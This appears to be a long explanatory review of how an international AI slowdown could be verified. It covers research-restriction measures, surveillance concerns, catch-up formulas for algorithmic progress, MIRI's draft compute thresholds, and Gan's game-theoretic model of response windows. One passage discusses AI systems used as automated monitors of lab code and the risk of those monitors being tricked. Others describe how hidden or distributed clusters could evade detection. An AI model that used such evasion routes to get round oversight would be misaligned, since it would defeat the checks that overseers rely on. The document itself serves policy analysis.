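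Whole-Lab Inspection therefore makes a slowdown among known companies much more feasible in the near term. Its supporters make the broader claim that an international slowdown is ready now, which is true only if the hidden stock of chips is also too small to matter.

### Verifying limits on research

Some proposals would restrict chips and research into better algorithms. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) lists 28 measures that could help check compliance with research restrictions. He does not say which research governments should ban.

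How easy research is to detect depends mainly on how much compute it needs. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett of the algorithmic innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s, an amount Scher calls "effectively undetectable".

However, many ideas that work on a small model fail on a large one, and the benefits of some of the most important innovations vary with scale. A secret team could find promising ideas with a few chips, but it would need many more chips to learn which ideas improve a frontier model. Scher expects work at that scale to be easier to detect.

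A team that made discoveries on a small secret cluster would want to use them on a large one, and most large clusters would be monitored. Inspectors could review the code for each training run there for relevant undeclared methods. This check would fail if the team had enough hidden chips for the large training run too.

Scher thinks automated checks are the best way to monitor known AI companies. An AI system could read their code, experiment logs and research documents and report only suspected violations, which would protect other secrets. Inspectors would still have to make sure the system had access to everything and that nobody had tricked it. Human auditors could also work at the companies full time, as inspectors have at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. If an agreement also banned work on better AI chips, the few companies that supply design software and manufacture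 advanced chips could help detect such work.

Other activities are only partly observable. Inspectors could monitor what people ask AI models to do, but a model can run on so few chips that inspectors would have to monitor nearly all chips. Improvements to training data are hard to recognise. Tests might show that a model is more capable than its permitted training could explain, but inspectors would need access to the model to run them. The results would also not be proof, because researchers cannot predict capabilities well enough.

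A ban could slow even research that nobody could monitor, because most people obey the law and investors avoid illegal work. Scher guesses that total effort on frontier research would fall to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, and calls this estimate speculative. If effort had the same diminishing returns as compute in Gan's model, research would still advance at 10% to 32% of its earlier speed.

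Scher thinks secret data centres are the hardest problem, especially once AI systems can do most AI research. Until then, a secret project needs rare human experts as well as chips, but afterward it may need only chips and a copy of a capable model. He is unsure how easy it will be to verify restrictions on research.

### The surveillance objection

Carlsmith objects to the surveillance that rival countries would need if they wanted to be very confident of each other's compliance. To be highly confident that nobody was secretly improving algorithms, they would have to watch researchers closely in every country, including hostile ones. He calls this surveillance "extremely scary", even if AI helped to protect people's privacy. A government could use the same system to find its political opponents.

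Part of Scher's answer is that few people would need to be monitored. He thinks tens of thousands is a reasonable estimate of the number of researchers relevant to the frontier. But the estimates he cites range from thousands, for technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, for all software engineers. Monitoring only a short list of people would miss an outsider who finds a new approach, while extending the list far enough to include such people would come close to the system Carlsmith fears.

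Scher also observes that people object less to intensive monitoring of AI systems than of humans. As AI systems take over research, inspectors could monitor those systems and leave most scientists alone. This would work for large models in monitored data centres, but some smaller models can run on consumer hardware, and monitoring those would mean monitoring people's own computers.

The measures on Scher's list differ greatly in how intrusive they are. He warns that governments could misuse some of them for political repression or to suppress legitimate research. He thinks whistleblowing carries little risk of abuse, but that some others would need extremely careful design to prevent it.

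Carlsmith himself replies that a slowdown may not need such high confidence, because he guesses that controlling compute could prevent catastrophe for at least a few years. During that time, countries could rely on whistleblowers, ordinary intelligence work and inspections at known companies. The longer the slowdown lasted, the more a missed discovery could matter, and the stronger the case for intrusive surveillance. His objection is therefore much more serious for a ban lasting decades than for a pause of two or three years.

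### Which alternatives stay hidden

| Alternative | What could reveal it | What could escape |
|---|---|---|
| Rival company that accepts inspectors | Whole-Lab Inspection, code review, whistleblowers | Work done elsewhere |
| Secret site above about 10 megawatts | Satellite images, electricity data, chip records | Its purpose, until someone goes inside |
| Many small secret sites | Chip records, whistleblowers, intelligence | Individual clusters of about 5,000 chips or fewer |
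| Cheaper training methods | Review of training at monitored sites, publications | Early experiments on a few chips |
| New kinds of AI that run on ordinary computers | Publications, informants | Almost any private work |
| Developer in a country outside the agreement | Satellite images, intelligence | Details of its research |

None of these methods can reliably find a few people secretly testing an idea on a handful of chips. Inspectors would probably learn of the work only if someone talked about it, published it or tried to use it on a monitored cluster.

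## How quickly cheaper methods and other hardware get under a compute limit

Suppose the leading countries stop at some level of capability, and a secret project elsewhere continues with a tenth of the compute used to train their best system. The project can train an equally capable system once better algorithms have cut the compute required to a tenth. How long this takes depends on how much compute the project has and how fast algorithms improve. Estimates of the speed of improvement differ by a factor of about twenty.

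### The catch-up formula

Let s be the follower's compute as a share of the compute behind the frozen frontier. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. After t years, the frozen level takes only 1/g^t of the compute it took originally. The follower draws level when that fraction has fallen to s, so

catch-up time in years = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. The follower's own compute stays fixed in this calculation.

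| Yearly fall in the compute needed (g) | Catch-up time with 10% of the compute | Catch-up time with 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 25 months | 50 months |
| 6-fold | 15 months | 31 months |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 20 months |
| 60-fold | 7 months | 13 months |

A follower with 1% of the compute needs twice as long to catch up as one with 10%, because it has to wait for two tenfold improvements instead of one. Carlsmith cites a rate at which the compute required halves every eight months, which is slightly slower than threefold progress a year. At that rate, a follower with 1% would need about four and a half years.

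The formula also assumes that the follower has the leader's methods from the start, which is often unrealistic. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found that the compute developers need to reach a given capability differs by a factor of up to 61, and that knowledge may spread more slowly than often assumed. A follower whose methods need d times as much compute as the leader's needs an extra ln(d)/ln(g) years. If d is ten, a follower with 10% of the compute takes as long as one with 1% of the compute and the leader's methods.

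A follower can finish sooner by starting earlier and training for longer. Suppose the leader trained its system in three months and the follower has a tenth as many chips. With threefold progress a year, the follower could start a three-month run after 25 months and finish after 28. If it trained for nine months instead, it could start after 13 months and finish after 22.

### Why the estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold

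Carlsmith's halving time comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho and colleagues, 2024). *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that Ho and colleagues studied 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. The 95% confidence interval is 4.5 to 14.3 months. Across that range, a follower with 10% of the compute would catch up in 15 months to four years.

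This estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. It excludes later gains from post-training, such as those from teaching the model to reason step by step before it answers.

Models are hard to compare over many years because each new generation soon scores close to the maximum on existing tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) dealt with this by combining 1,324 results from 179 models and 38 tests into one capability score per model. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, the paper's main estimate was sixfold progress a year, with a range of twofold to fiftyfold across families of models.

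Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) used a simpler method in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025). For each capability level he studied, he picked out the models that had reached it with less training compute than any earlier model. He then fitted a line through those models to estimate how fast the required compute fell. His data ran from 2023 to 2025 and included some gains from post-training. The median decline was 16-fold a year, and an average weighted by his judgement of each level's importance was about 60-fold.

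The individual lines ranged from about twofold to 30,000-fold a year. Scher's best guess is 20-fold, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200. He also compared two models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The newer one came out seven and a half months later, took about a tenth of the compute to train, and did better on tests.

Part of the disagreement is about what to measure. Scher wanted to know how little compute developers need to repeat something that another model has already done. These developers already know it is possible, and they can train on the stronger model's outputs. Ho and colleagues tried to leave out models trained this way in their main analysis. Training on a stronger model's outputs can save a great deal of compute. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a small language model that kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the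 compute.

Scher's measure is the more relevant one for a follower trying to match a frozen frontier, if it can get the frozen system's outputs. It is less relevant for a follower trying to go further, because that follower has no stronger model to copy. A secret project might therefore catch up quickly and then slow down.

A reader of Scher's post argued that his figures were too high because developers increasingly train models to do well on tests, and test questions end up in the training data. The reader added that many newer models use more compute each time they answer, which a count of training compute doesn't include. Scher accepted the two points about tests as important limitations. He worried less about the cost of running a model, since he expects it to be small compared with the budget of a dangerous user. Their predictions for the following year were fairly close, with Scher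 predicting a 20-fold fall and the reader a fall of about 13-fold.

Other evidence suggests slower improvement. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that better methods bring a threefold improvement a year. The estimate is based on the falling price of reaching a fixed score with openly available models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. It covers only a few tests and a small group of models over a short period. Even the 2024 estimate may be too high, because it relies on the assumption that all developers had equally good methods at any given date. Epoch AI reports an argument by the researcher Parker Whitfill that correcting this could make the estimated growth as much as nine times slower.

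The newsletter's best guess is that methods become ten times more compute-efficient each year, with an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50. A follower with 10% of the compute would then take one year to catch up, with a range from seven months to more than three years. These estimates are hard to narrow much at present because companies often do not publish how much compute they used.

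MIRI's draft agreement, which is outside this literature, provides one rough check. It estimates that an American pause would last about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. China has about a fifth as much AI compute as the United States. For a fifth of the compute, the formula gives a catch-up time of 18 months if progress is threefold a year and seven months if it is 16-fold. The comparison slightly favours the higher rates, but Chinese companies would also be adding chips, and national totals are a poor guide to the size of one company's training run.

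### Whether progress would continue during a pause

All these estimates come from years when developers were buying more and more compute. A pause would change that. Some methods help only in large training runs, and researchers need compute to find out which methods work.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to explain the progress in pretraining between 2012 and 2023, which was 22,000-fold by the 2024 estimate. They removed improvements one at a time from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by a factor of less than 10. From other research, they estimate that the improvements they did not test reduced it by another factor of less than 10. So at small scale, methods had improved by a factor of less than 100.

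Gundlach and colleagues attributed most of the missing progress to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which replaced the older LSTM. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the training run. Epoch AI interprets their results as a 6-fold saving in compute at 10^15 FLOP and a 26-fold saving at 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the compute levels of 2023. At those levels, the transformer and a better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data accounted for 88% of the progress they could explain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

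This could make a pause last much longer. An improvement of less than 100-fold over 11 years averages at most about 1.5-fold a year. If a follower with 10% of the compute could rely only on gains like these, it would need at least five and a half years to catch up.

But that figure is probably too reassuring. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results about 100,000-fold to reach the scale of 2023. They did not test post-training, and they relied on others' estimates for better data. Epoch AI points out that models improved over the year before its article even though training compute grew little. It thinks better data is the likelier explanation. Nobody knows how much the benefits of better data depend on scale.

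A serious secret project would also be large enough to get most of the known benefit of the transformer. With a few hundred chips, it could carry out a run of 10^24 FLOP, about ten times the scale to which Gundlach and colleagues extended their results. The methods it would miss for lack of scale would mainly be future ones that work only in still larger runs.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* attributes most progress at the frontier to more compute, and suggests that this progress could slow significantly if developers had to rely on better methods instead. It finds that technical progress has its largest effects below the frontier. If this is right, a limit on compute would hold back the leaders more than the developers behind them.

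*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a simple model in which better algorithms raise capability only while there is enough training compute to use them, after which capability stagnates. It adds that a long-term limit on compute might lead researchers to develop methods that get more from small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. The historical rate of improvement for small runs would then be a poor guide, because the best-funded companies had little reason to work on them.

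Research also takes compute. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a University of Chicago team's review of past advances, which found that the largest ones needed a great deal of compute to develop and validate. A secret project without that much compute could still use everything that companies had tested before the pause.

By this formula, halving the speed of progress doubles the catch-up time. If a pause slowed progress from sixfold to about 2.4-fold a year, a follower with 10% of the compute would need 31 months to catch up instead of 15. Automated research would shorten the catch-up time. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that AI systems may take over algorithmic research relatively early, since it consists largely of standard engineering and intellectual work. Doubling the speed of progress would cut the 15 months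 to under eight.

One of Carlsmith's biggest uncertainties is how difficult it would be to restrict algorithms. His guess that controls on compute could hold for at least a few years is easier to defend at the lower rates of algorithmic progress. If algorithms become three to six times more efficient each year, even a follower with 1% of the compute needs between two and a half and four years to catch up. At 16 times a year, it needs less than two, so his guess would hold only if research slowed markedly or the follower had very few chips.

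A single discovery could make any of these calculations wrong. *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimates that the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of roughly seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. If a secret project made an equally valuable discovery at the start of a pause, a catch-up time of 25 months would shrink to about four. MIRI's draft agreement describes such discoveries as especially worrying because they might come with little warning, whereas steady progress would give governments time to see that their limits were failing.

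### Small clusters and ordinary machines

Limits on compute have to apply to any machine that can train AI. The draft agreement therefore measures a group of chips by its total computing power, in NVIDIA H100s, whoever made the chips and whatever they were designed for. Google's chips and Chinese chips count, and so does ordinary hardware adapted for AI. Any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared and monitored site.

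Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. These chips could do 10^22 FLOP in about a week and 10^24 in two years under MIRI's assumptions, which it calls realistic but optimistic. The largest training runs have probably passed 10^26 FLOP, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). At that rate, a single unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s would take 200 years to do 10^26 FLOP.

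A project could instead connect many small clusters over the internet. Twenty clusters of 16 H100s could do 10^24 FLOP in about five weeks if they lost no efficiency. The draft forbids this by treating chips that work on the same task as one cluster, wherever they are. Inspectors would still have to discover that 20 apparently separate and legal clusters were working together. In April 2026 MIRI published an analysis of how to catch such operations during a pause.

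Spreading a training run across distant sites wastes some of the chips' time, because the chips exchange results frequently and ordinary internet connections are much slower than the cables inside a data centre. But a follower can make up for a fixed loss by waiting for better methods. If half the compute were wasted, the follower would need an extra seven or eight months if methods improved threefold a year, or two months if they improved 60-fold a year.

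A government that ignored the 16-chip rule could do far more at a single hidden site. A country could probably hide a cluster of 5,000 H100s. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second, about 40% of its rated speed, the cluster would do about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 90 days, or 16% of a run of 10^26 FLOP. With threefold progress a year, such a site could match today's largest runs in about 20 months, or in eight months with 16-fold progress a year.

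Better hardware shortens the wait further if the follower can buy it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that computing per dollar improves about 1.3-fold a year. If methods improved threefold a year, a follower starting with 10% of the compute would catch up in 25 months without better hardware, or in 20 if it kept spending the same amount on up-to-date chips.

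*The Closing Window* (2026) says that if the trend reached the point where one consumer graphics card could train a catastrophically dangerous model, governing AI through compute would probably become infeasible. Suppose such a card does a tenth of the useful work of an H100 and runs for a year. A system that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would come within its reach after about ten years of progress at threefold a year, six years at sixfold or four years at 16-fold.

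Those dates require methods to become about 80,000 times more efficient, and nobody knows whether that is possible on such small machines. A consumer card also has far less memory than a cluster, which would limit the size of the models it could train. Home-made frontier AI is therefore a worry mainly if a pause lasts decades, as MIRI thinks it may need to.

Entirely different designs for AI are even harder to plan for. MIRI expects they would probably need much less compute than today's systems, and concedes that its agreement "would not be robust to their success". There is no past trend to help estimate when one might succeed. The draft agreement would let governments extend its research restrictions to a new design that seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

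### Lowering the limit as methods improve

Supporters of a compute limit can respond to methods that need less compute by proposing to lower the limit. MIRI's draft allows for this and gives enough detail to work out what would happen.

The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and could use only methods on an approved list. Smaller runs would need no permission. The draft would also ban giving an existing model more than 10^23 FLOP of further training, because developers have already released many powerful models that governments cannot take back.

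The main ban is strict by present standards. It would rule out DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and its threshold is about a hundredth of the compute used in the largest training runs. If the limit never changed and methods became three times as efficient each year, then after about four years a legal run could match a system that now takes 10^26 FLOP. If they became 16 times as efficient each year, it would take about 20 months.

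How soon governments must lower the limit therefore depends on how capable an AI system has to be before it is dangerous. They could leave the limit alone for a few years if the danger begins well above today's most capable systems, but would have to act much sooner if a slightly better system could be catastrophic. MIRI says nobody knows what scale of training would be particularly dangerous, so it chose a low starting limit.

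Governments would have to divide the limit by g every year to keep the most capable legal system at the same level. The table shows how many H100s it would take to reach the falling limit in 90 days, again assuming each does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP a second.

| Years after the start | 3-fold progress | 6-fold progress | 16-fold progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 320 chips | 320 chips | 320 chips |
| 1 | 107 | 54 | 20 |
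| 2 | 36 | 9 | 1 or 2 |
| 3 | 12 | 1 or 2 | less than 1 |

Lowering the limit is easy compared with detecting violations. MIRI thinks inspectors could probably find data centres with 10,000 chips fairly easily, is unsure about those with 1,000, and expects that finding clusters of fewer than 100 may be quite difficult. A run of 10^24 FLOP is therefore already hard to detect when the agreement begins. After two years of threefold annual progress, a violation takes only 36 chips. At 2025 prices, the cost of the chips needed falls from about $10 million to about $1.1 million.

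After about 33 months of threefold annual progress, 16 chips are enough for a violation. With 16-fold annual progress, this takes 13 months. The draft allows anyone to keep 16 chips without monitoring, so the violation could then take place on equipment that nobody has to declare. Governments could lower the limit on unmonitored clusters, and MIRI mentions eight H100s as a possibility. With threefold annual progress, this would gain them seven or eight months.

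The lower threshold starts at 10^22 FLOP, which would take one H100 more than nine months to reach, so people with a few chips are unlikely to need permission. If that threshold also fell threefold a year, then after two years one chip could reach it in about a month, and inspectors would have to approve training on single chips. If governments left the threshold unchanged, training runs below it would produce more capable models each year without oversight.

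Governments would also need to know how far to lower the limits. If methods improve between 2-fold and 50-fold a year, Epoch AI's range, the right reduction after two years is between 4-fold and 2,500-fold. MIRI wants inspectors to monitor medium-sized training runs partly to see how much capability a given amount of compute now produces. This would give better evidence than today's estimates, as long as the monitored developers were using methods as good as those of a secret project.

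Lowering the limit could also take time. Under the draft, the head of the technical body could change a threshold immediately if waiting would create a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both approved it. A country with a secret project would have a reason to refuse, and a country whose companies depended on training allowed under the existing limit might refuse because of the cost.

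For these reasons, MIRI does not rely on falling limits alone and would also ban research that makes frontier systems more efficient. Scher's speculative guess about such a ban implied that progress would slow to between 10% and 32% of its earlier speed. If methods would otherwise have improved threefold a year, a violation after two years would take 160 to 260 chips with the ban, instead of 36 without it. If they would have improved 16-fold a year, it would take 55 to 185 chips instead of one or two.

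On these figures, a ban on research would do more than lower thresholds would to keep violations large enough to find. But it would have to work well in every country with skilled researchers, including any that were trying to cheat. A government planning a two-year pause could accept this uncertainty if progress is near threefold, since a follower with 10% of the leaders' compute would only just be catching up when the pause ended. If progress is near 16-fold, even a two-year pause would depend on restricting research or keeping secret projects far below 10% of the leaders' compute.

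## How much time is left to answer a secret advance

Suppose two rival countries stop work on AI capabilities, and a year later one of them secretly starts again. The other then has only its response window to find out and restart its own work.

*Agreements Have a Clock*, the paper by Gan that supplied the formula for research speed, estimates how long this window is and how it changes during a pause. Its calculation connects the two sides of the dispute, because how fast a follower can catch up determines how much monitoring an agreement needs, and the cost of that monitoring determines how long both countries will want to stay in.

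### How long a halted leader stays ahead

When a leader halts, the follower gains on it in two ways. Its own research moves it forward at a speed a. Diffusion closes a fixed share δ of the remaining gap each month. If the gap is G, it therefore shrinks by a + δG a month. Solving that equation gives the gap after t months, starting from G₀:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when the gap is zero. The catch-up time is then

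T = ln(1 + u)/δ, where u = δG₀/a

The ratio u compares diffusion with the follower's own research at the moment the leader halts.

Diffusion fades as a follower catches up with the leader, because there is less left to copy. Near the end there is almost nothing, and the follower has to close the remaining gap with its own research, which may be slow.

If a follower is six months behind, was keeping pace until the leader halted, and gets 80% of its progress from diffusion, then u is about 3.9, δ is about 13% a month, and catching up takes 12 months. The follower closes about 69% of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six. A follower that kept pace through its own research alone, and continued at the same speed, would close the whole gap in six months. So the more a follower depends on diffusion, the longer a halted leader stays ahead.

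Gan inferred the share of progress that comes from diffusion rather than measuring it. He took two judgements from the AI Futures Project, a lead of four to eight months and a catch-up time of about 12 months, and calculated the share that would make them consistent. That share is 94% for a four-month lead, 80% for a six-month lead and 58% for an eight-month lead. In his full model, where research speeds up as AI improves, it is 81%.

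### Pausing alone and pausing together

On these assumptions, a leader can pause alone for up to 12 months without losing its place. Gan also estimates how pausing changes the risk of catastrophe, in a scenario where unrestrained development by the leader alone carries a 75% risk. If both countries race, the combined risk is 80%. The risk falls to 29% if the leader pauses alone for 12 months and continues its safety research, and to 27% if both pause for 12 months.

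The last two figures differ surprisingly little, but a mutual pause, unlike a unilateral one, can continue after the first year. The risk falls to about 7% if a mutual pause lasts 24 months and 2.3% if it lasts 36.

These figures all assume that the first country to finish removes the danger from both, perhaps by intervening against its rival's programme. If the follower completes its own development, the risk is 99% in a race, 94% with a unilateral 12-month pause and 79% with a mutual 24-month pause. A unilateral pause then reduces the risk very little, because the follower is still building the same dangerous systems with less safety research.

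A leader could also slow down without stopping. Gan finds that the leader has to keep at least 0.85% of its compute on capability research to stay ahead until it finishes. If it keeps only 0.5% there and puts a quarter of its compute on safety, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. But even at 0.85%, the leader would have almost no time left by the end to respond to a secret advance. With 5% on capability research and 25% on safety, it always has at least four and a half months to respond, and the combined risk is 41%.

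Two of the AI Futures Project's options for American law do worse than racing when the follower does not slow down. A cap on monthly risk raises the combined risk from 80% to 97%, and a rule that allows only older models to help with research raises it to 87%. Both rules slow the leader mainly in the last and most dangerous stage, which gives the follower time to catch up. Each would lower the risk if the leader had no rival.

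### Why the window shrinks while everyone complies

During a mutual pause, the capability gap stays the same because neither country does capability research and the follower does not adopt the leader's methods. But chips keep accumulating. In the model, compute doubles every six months and research speed doubles every year. A country that starts cheating after a year therefore starts at the same capability as one that cheats on the first day, but does research twice as fast.

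In the full model, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 months after two. The simple formula gives similar results. Doubling *a* halves *u* and reduces *T* from 12 months to about 8.2, and doubling *a* again reduces *T* to about 5.1.

A detection standard that is good enough at first can therefore fail later. If an agreement requires inspectors to detect any breach within a year, they will discover a breach at the start no later than when the follower draws level. If a breach occurs at month 12 and they discover it ten months later, they still meet the standard, but by then the follower has been ahead for more than a month.

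Plan A's pause would last five years. If compute doubled every six months throughout, it would grow about a thousandfold, research would be 32 times as fast, and by the simple formula the follower would need less than a month. Growth on that scale seems unlikely while large training runs are banned, for the reasons supporters of a pause give in the overhang argument. But the calculation shows why a long pause would have to limit the stock of chips as well as their use. If that stock stayed fixed, compute growth would no longer shrink the window. The window could still shrink if researchers discovered methods that need less compute during the pause, which Gan's clock does not count.

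### What monitoring has to achieve, and what countries would pay

Gan then asks whether two governments would join such an agreement and keep to it. In his model, each country gets a payoff of 1 for surviving. Strategic control of the future is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one gets ahead unopposed. He sets the risk of catastrophe at 10% if neither advances, 20% if one does and 40% if both do. Developing subtracts 0.8 from a country's payoff, and waiting subtracts 0.2.

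| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Both countries pause | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| A country advances and its rival does not respond in time | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both countries race | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| A country waits while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Without monitoring this is a prisoner's dilemma, not the stag hunt that Carlsmith describes, so both countries race and get 1.0 instead of 2.5.

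Monitoring changes this if a country that detects a breach restarts its own programme. The threat to restart is credible with these payoffs, because a cheated country gets 1.0 from racing and only 0.6 from continuing to wait. If it restarts, the cheat also gets 1.0.

A country that cheats can therefore gain 0.7, the difference between 3.2 and 2.5, or lose 1.5, the difference between 2.5 and 1.0. Cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection in time reaches 0.7/2.2, or about 32%. Let m be the average number of findings a month when somebody is cheating, and w the response window in months. The chance of a finding within the window is 1 − e^(−mw), so deterrence requires

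m ≥ 0.383/w

If the window is 12 months, m must be at least 0.032, which means inspectors would take at most 31 months on average to discover a breach. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

Monitoring costs each country 27 × m in the main example, and neither will pay more than the 1.5 it gains from the agreement. The highest intensity they will accept is 1.5/27, or about 0.056 findings a month. Deterrence and consent are both possible only while

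w ≥ 0.383/0.0556 = 6.89 months

Gan calls this the critical window. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings a month) | Payoff after paying for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

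By month 24, inspectors could still deter cheating, but each country would be giving up 1.8 to protect a gain of 1.5, so both would be better off racing. Even before month 18.9, the agreement is possible but not certain, because both governments will still race if each expects the other to cheat.

### What moves the date

| Change to the main example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
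|---|---|
| No change | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never starts |
| Restarting takes one month after a finding | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55% of control after a race | 10.8 |

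Cheaper monitoring has the largest effect. If its cost is halved, cooperation lasts until month 31.8 of a planned 36-month pause, when so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart before a cheater could overtake it. This result is the model's best argument for developing verification tools early. Preparing to restart quickly matters nearly as much, since every month a government spends arguing about how to respond shortens the agreement by about four months.

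In the main scenario, the follower's safety research is half as productive as the leader's. If the agreement raises it to the leader's level, a 36-month pause leaves a 1.6% risk of catastrophe instead of 2.3%, a cut of roughly a third. Gan applies that cut to the 10% risk in the game, which raises the payoff from cooperating to 2.6 and shortens the critical window to 5.4 months. Countries will then accept a higher monitoring cost and are less tempted to cheat. The benefit disappears if checking the safety work raises the cost of monitoring by more than 27%.

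Agreements between similar countries are harder to sustain. A follower that has as much compute as the leader and doesn't rely on diffusion, but is still six months behind, catches up in 4.4 months. At the original monitoring cost, the agreement can't start. At half that cost, the critical window is 3.45 months, so the agreement can start, but by Gan's formula it would last only about five months.

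If the two countries are also equal in capability, one that cheats is ahead from the first day, however closely the other monitors it. How long cooperation can last then depends on how large a lead must be to be decisive. Cooperation can last until month 12.4 if a decisive lead takes a year's worth of full-speed progress, but never begins if six months' worth is enough.

### How much weight the date can bear

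Month 18.9 illustrates how the mechanism works and is not a forecast. Gan chose the payoffs, and says no evidence guides the values for survival and control. The monitoring cost of 27 is equally arbitrary, and the date depends heavily on it. Nobody knows whether the monitoring systems engineers are now designing would cost half or twice that much relative to what governments stand to gain. The shrinking of the response window is better supported, because it follows from growing compute and appears in every version of the model that has a window.

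Deterrence in the game also falls far short of what most people would want from inspections. At the minimum intensity, a country that cheated would succeed 68% of the time. More monitoring would lower that figure, but the two countries would not accept much more. Even at the start of the pause, the most they would accept gives only a 49% chance of detecting a breach in time. Deterring a calculating government therefore takes much less monitoring than protecting against a reckless one, or one that values victory more than its rival thinks.

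Another assumption is that a country loses its strategic position as soon as its rival overtakes the frozen frontier, but this does not follow from the model. If the follower cheats from the first day and the leader waits the full 36 months before restarting, the follower overtakes the leader but then has nobody to copy. The leader still finishes first, in month 39.6. A temporary lead is therefore decisive only if the follower can use it at once, for instance to gain a military advantage. If all that matters is who finishes first, the main example exaggerates the danger of a breach by the follower.

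The risks in the game are also milder than those in Gan's own scenario, where a race has an 80% chance of ending in catastrophe. A leader facing that risk would rather keep waiting than answer a breach by racing. Its rival knows this, so the threat to restart does not deter it. Safety research during the pause makes a race more survivable, and after 6.1 months the threat becomes credible. Under these risks, cooperation is possible only from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Something other than the threat of a race would have to sustain the agreement for its first six months.

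Lower risk doesn't help either. If full-speed development by the leader carries a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat to resume racing is credible from the start, but avoiding a race is worth less. The agreement then lasts 0.1 months at the original monitoring cost and 5.3 months at half that cost. An agreement that relies on this threat works best when governments think a race would be bad but survivable.

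Gan's model leaves out some factors that could make agreements harder than it suggests. It assumes that every finding is true and public, whereas real monitoring produces false alarms and disputed evidence. Its cost of monitoring includes resources but not the secrets inspectors might learn. However, governments that expect to renew an agreement repeatedly have more to lose by breaking it, which could help it last.

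### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of released models suggest a lag of roughly four to eight months. Epoch AI combines many tests into one index, on which Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months. Open-weight models have been closer to the frontier, trailing closed models by an average of four months since January 2026, according to Epoch AI.

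It is less clear whether the gap is shrinking. According to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, Britain's AI Security Institute found that leading Chinese open-weight models matched closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. But the US government's testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), placed one of the same models, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind and said the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda and points to an independent index on which the gap has stayed roughly constant.

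In July 2026, a Chinese model called Kimi K3 seemed to overturn these estimates. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that the model had beaten the best American models in one set of coding tests. A fellow at the American Enterprise Institute wrote that China had caught up. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

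That looks premature. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but had fallen to ninth by mid-September (The Korea Times, *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*, 2026). British and American testers found that it performed significantly below the latest frontier models on cyber tasks (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). Zvi guessed that it was six months behind overall, and at least four, but added that "the months are denser now" (*On Kimi K3*). When progress is faster, the same lag in months is a larger gap in capability.

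Test scores can mislead in a similar way. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* describes a Bloomberg analysis in which the best Chinese score on one benchmark was 81.1 and the best American score was 83.4. That small difference doesn't show how many months of work it would take to close the gap.

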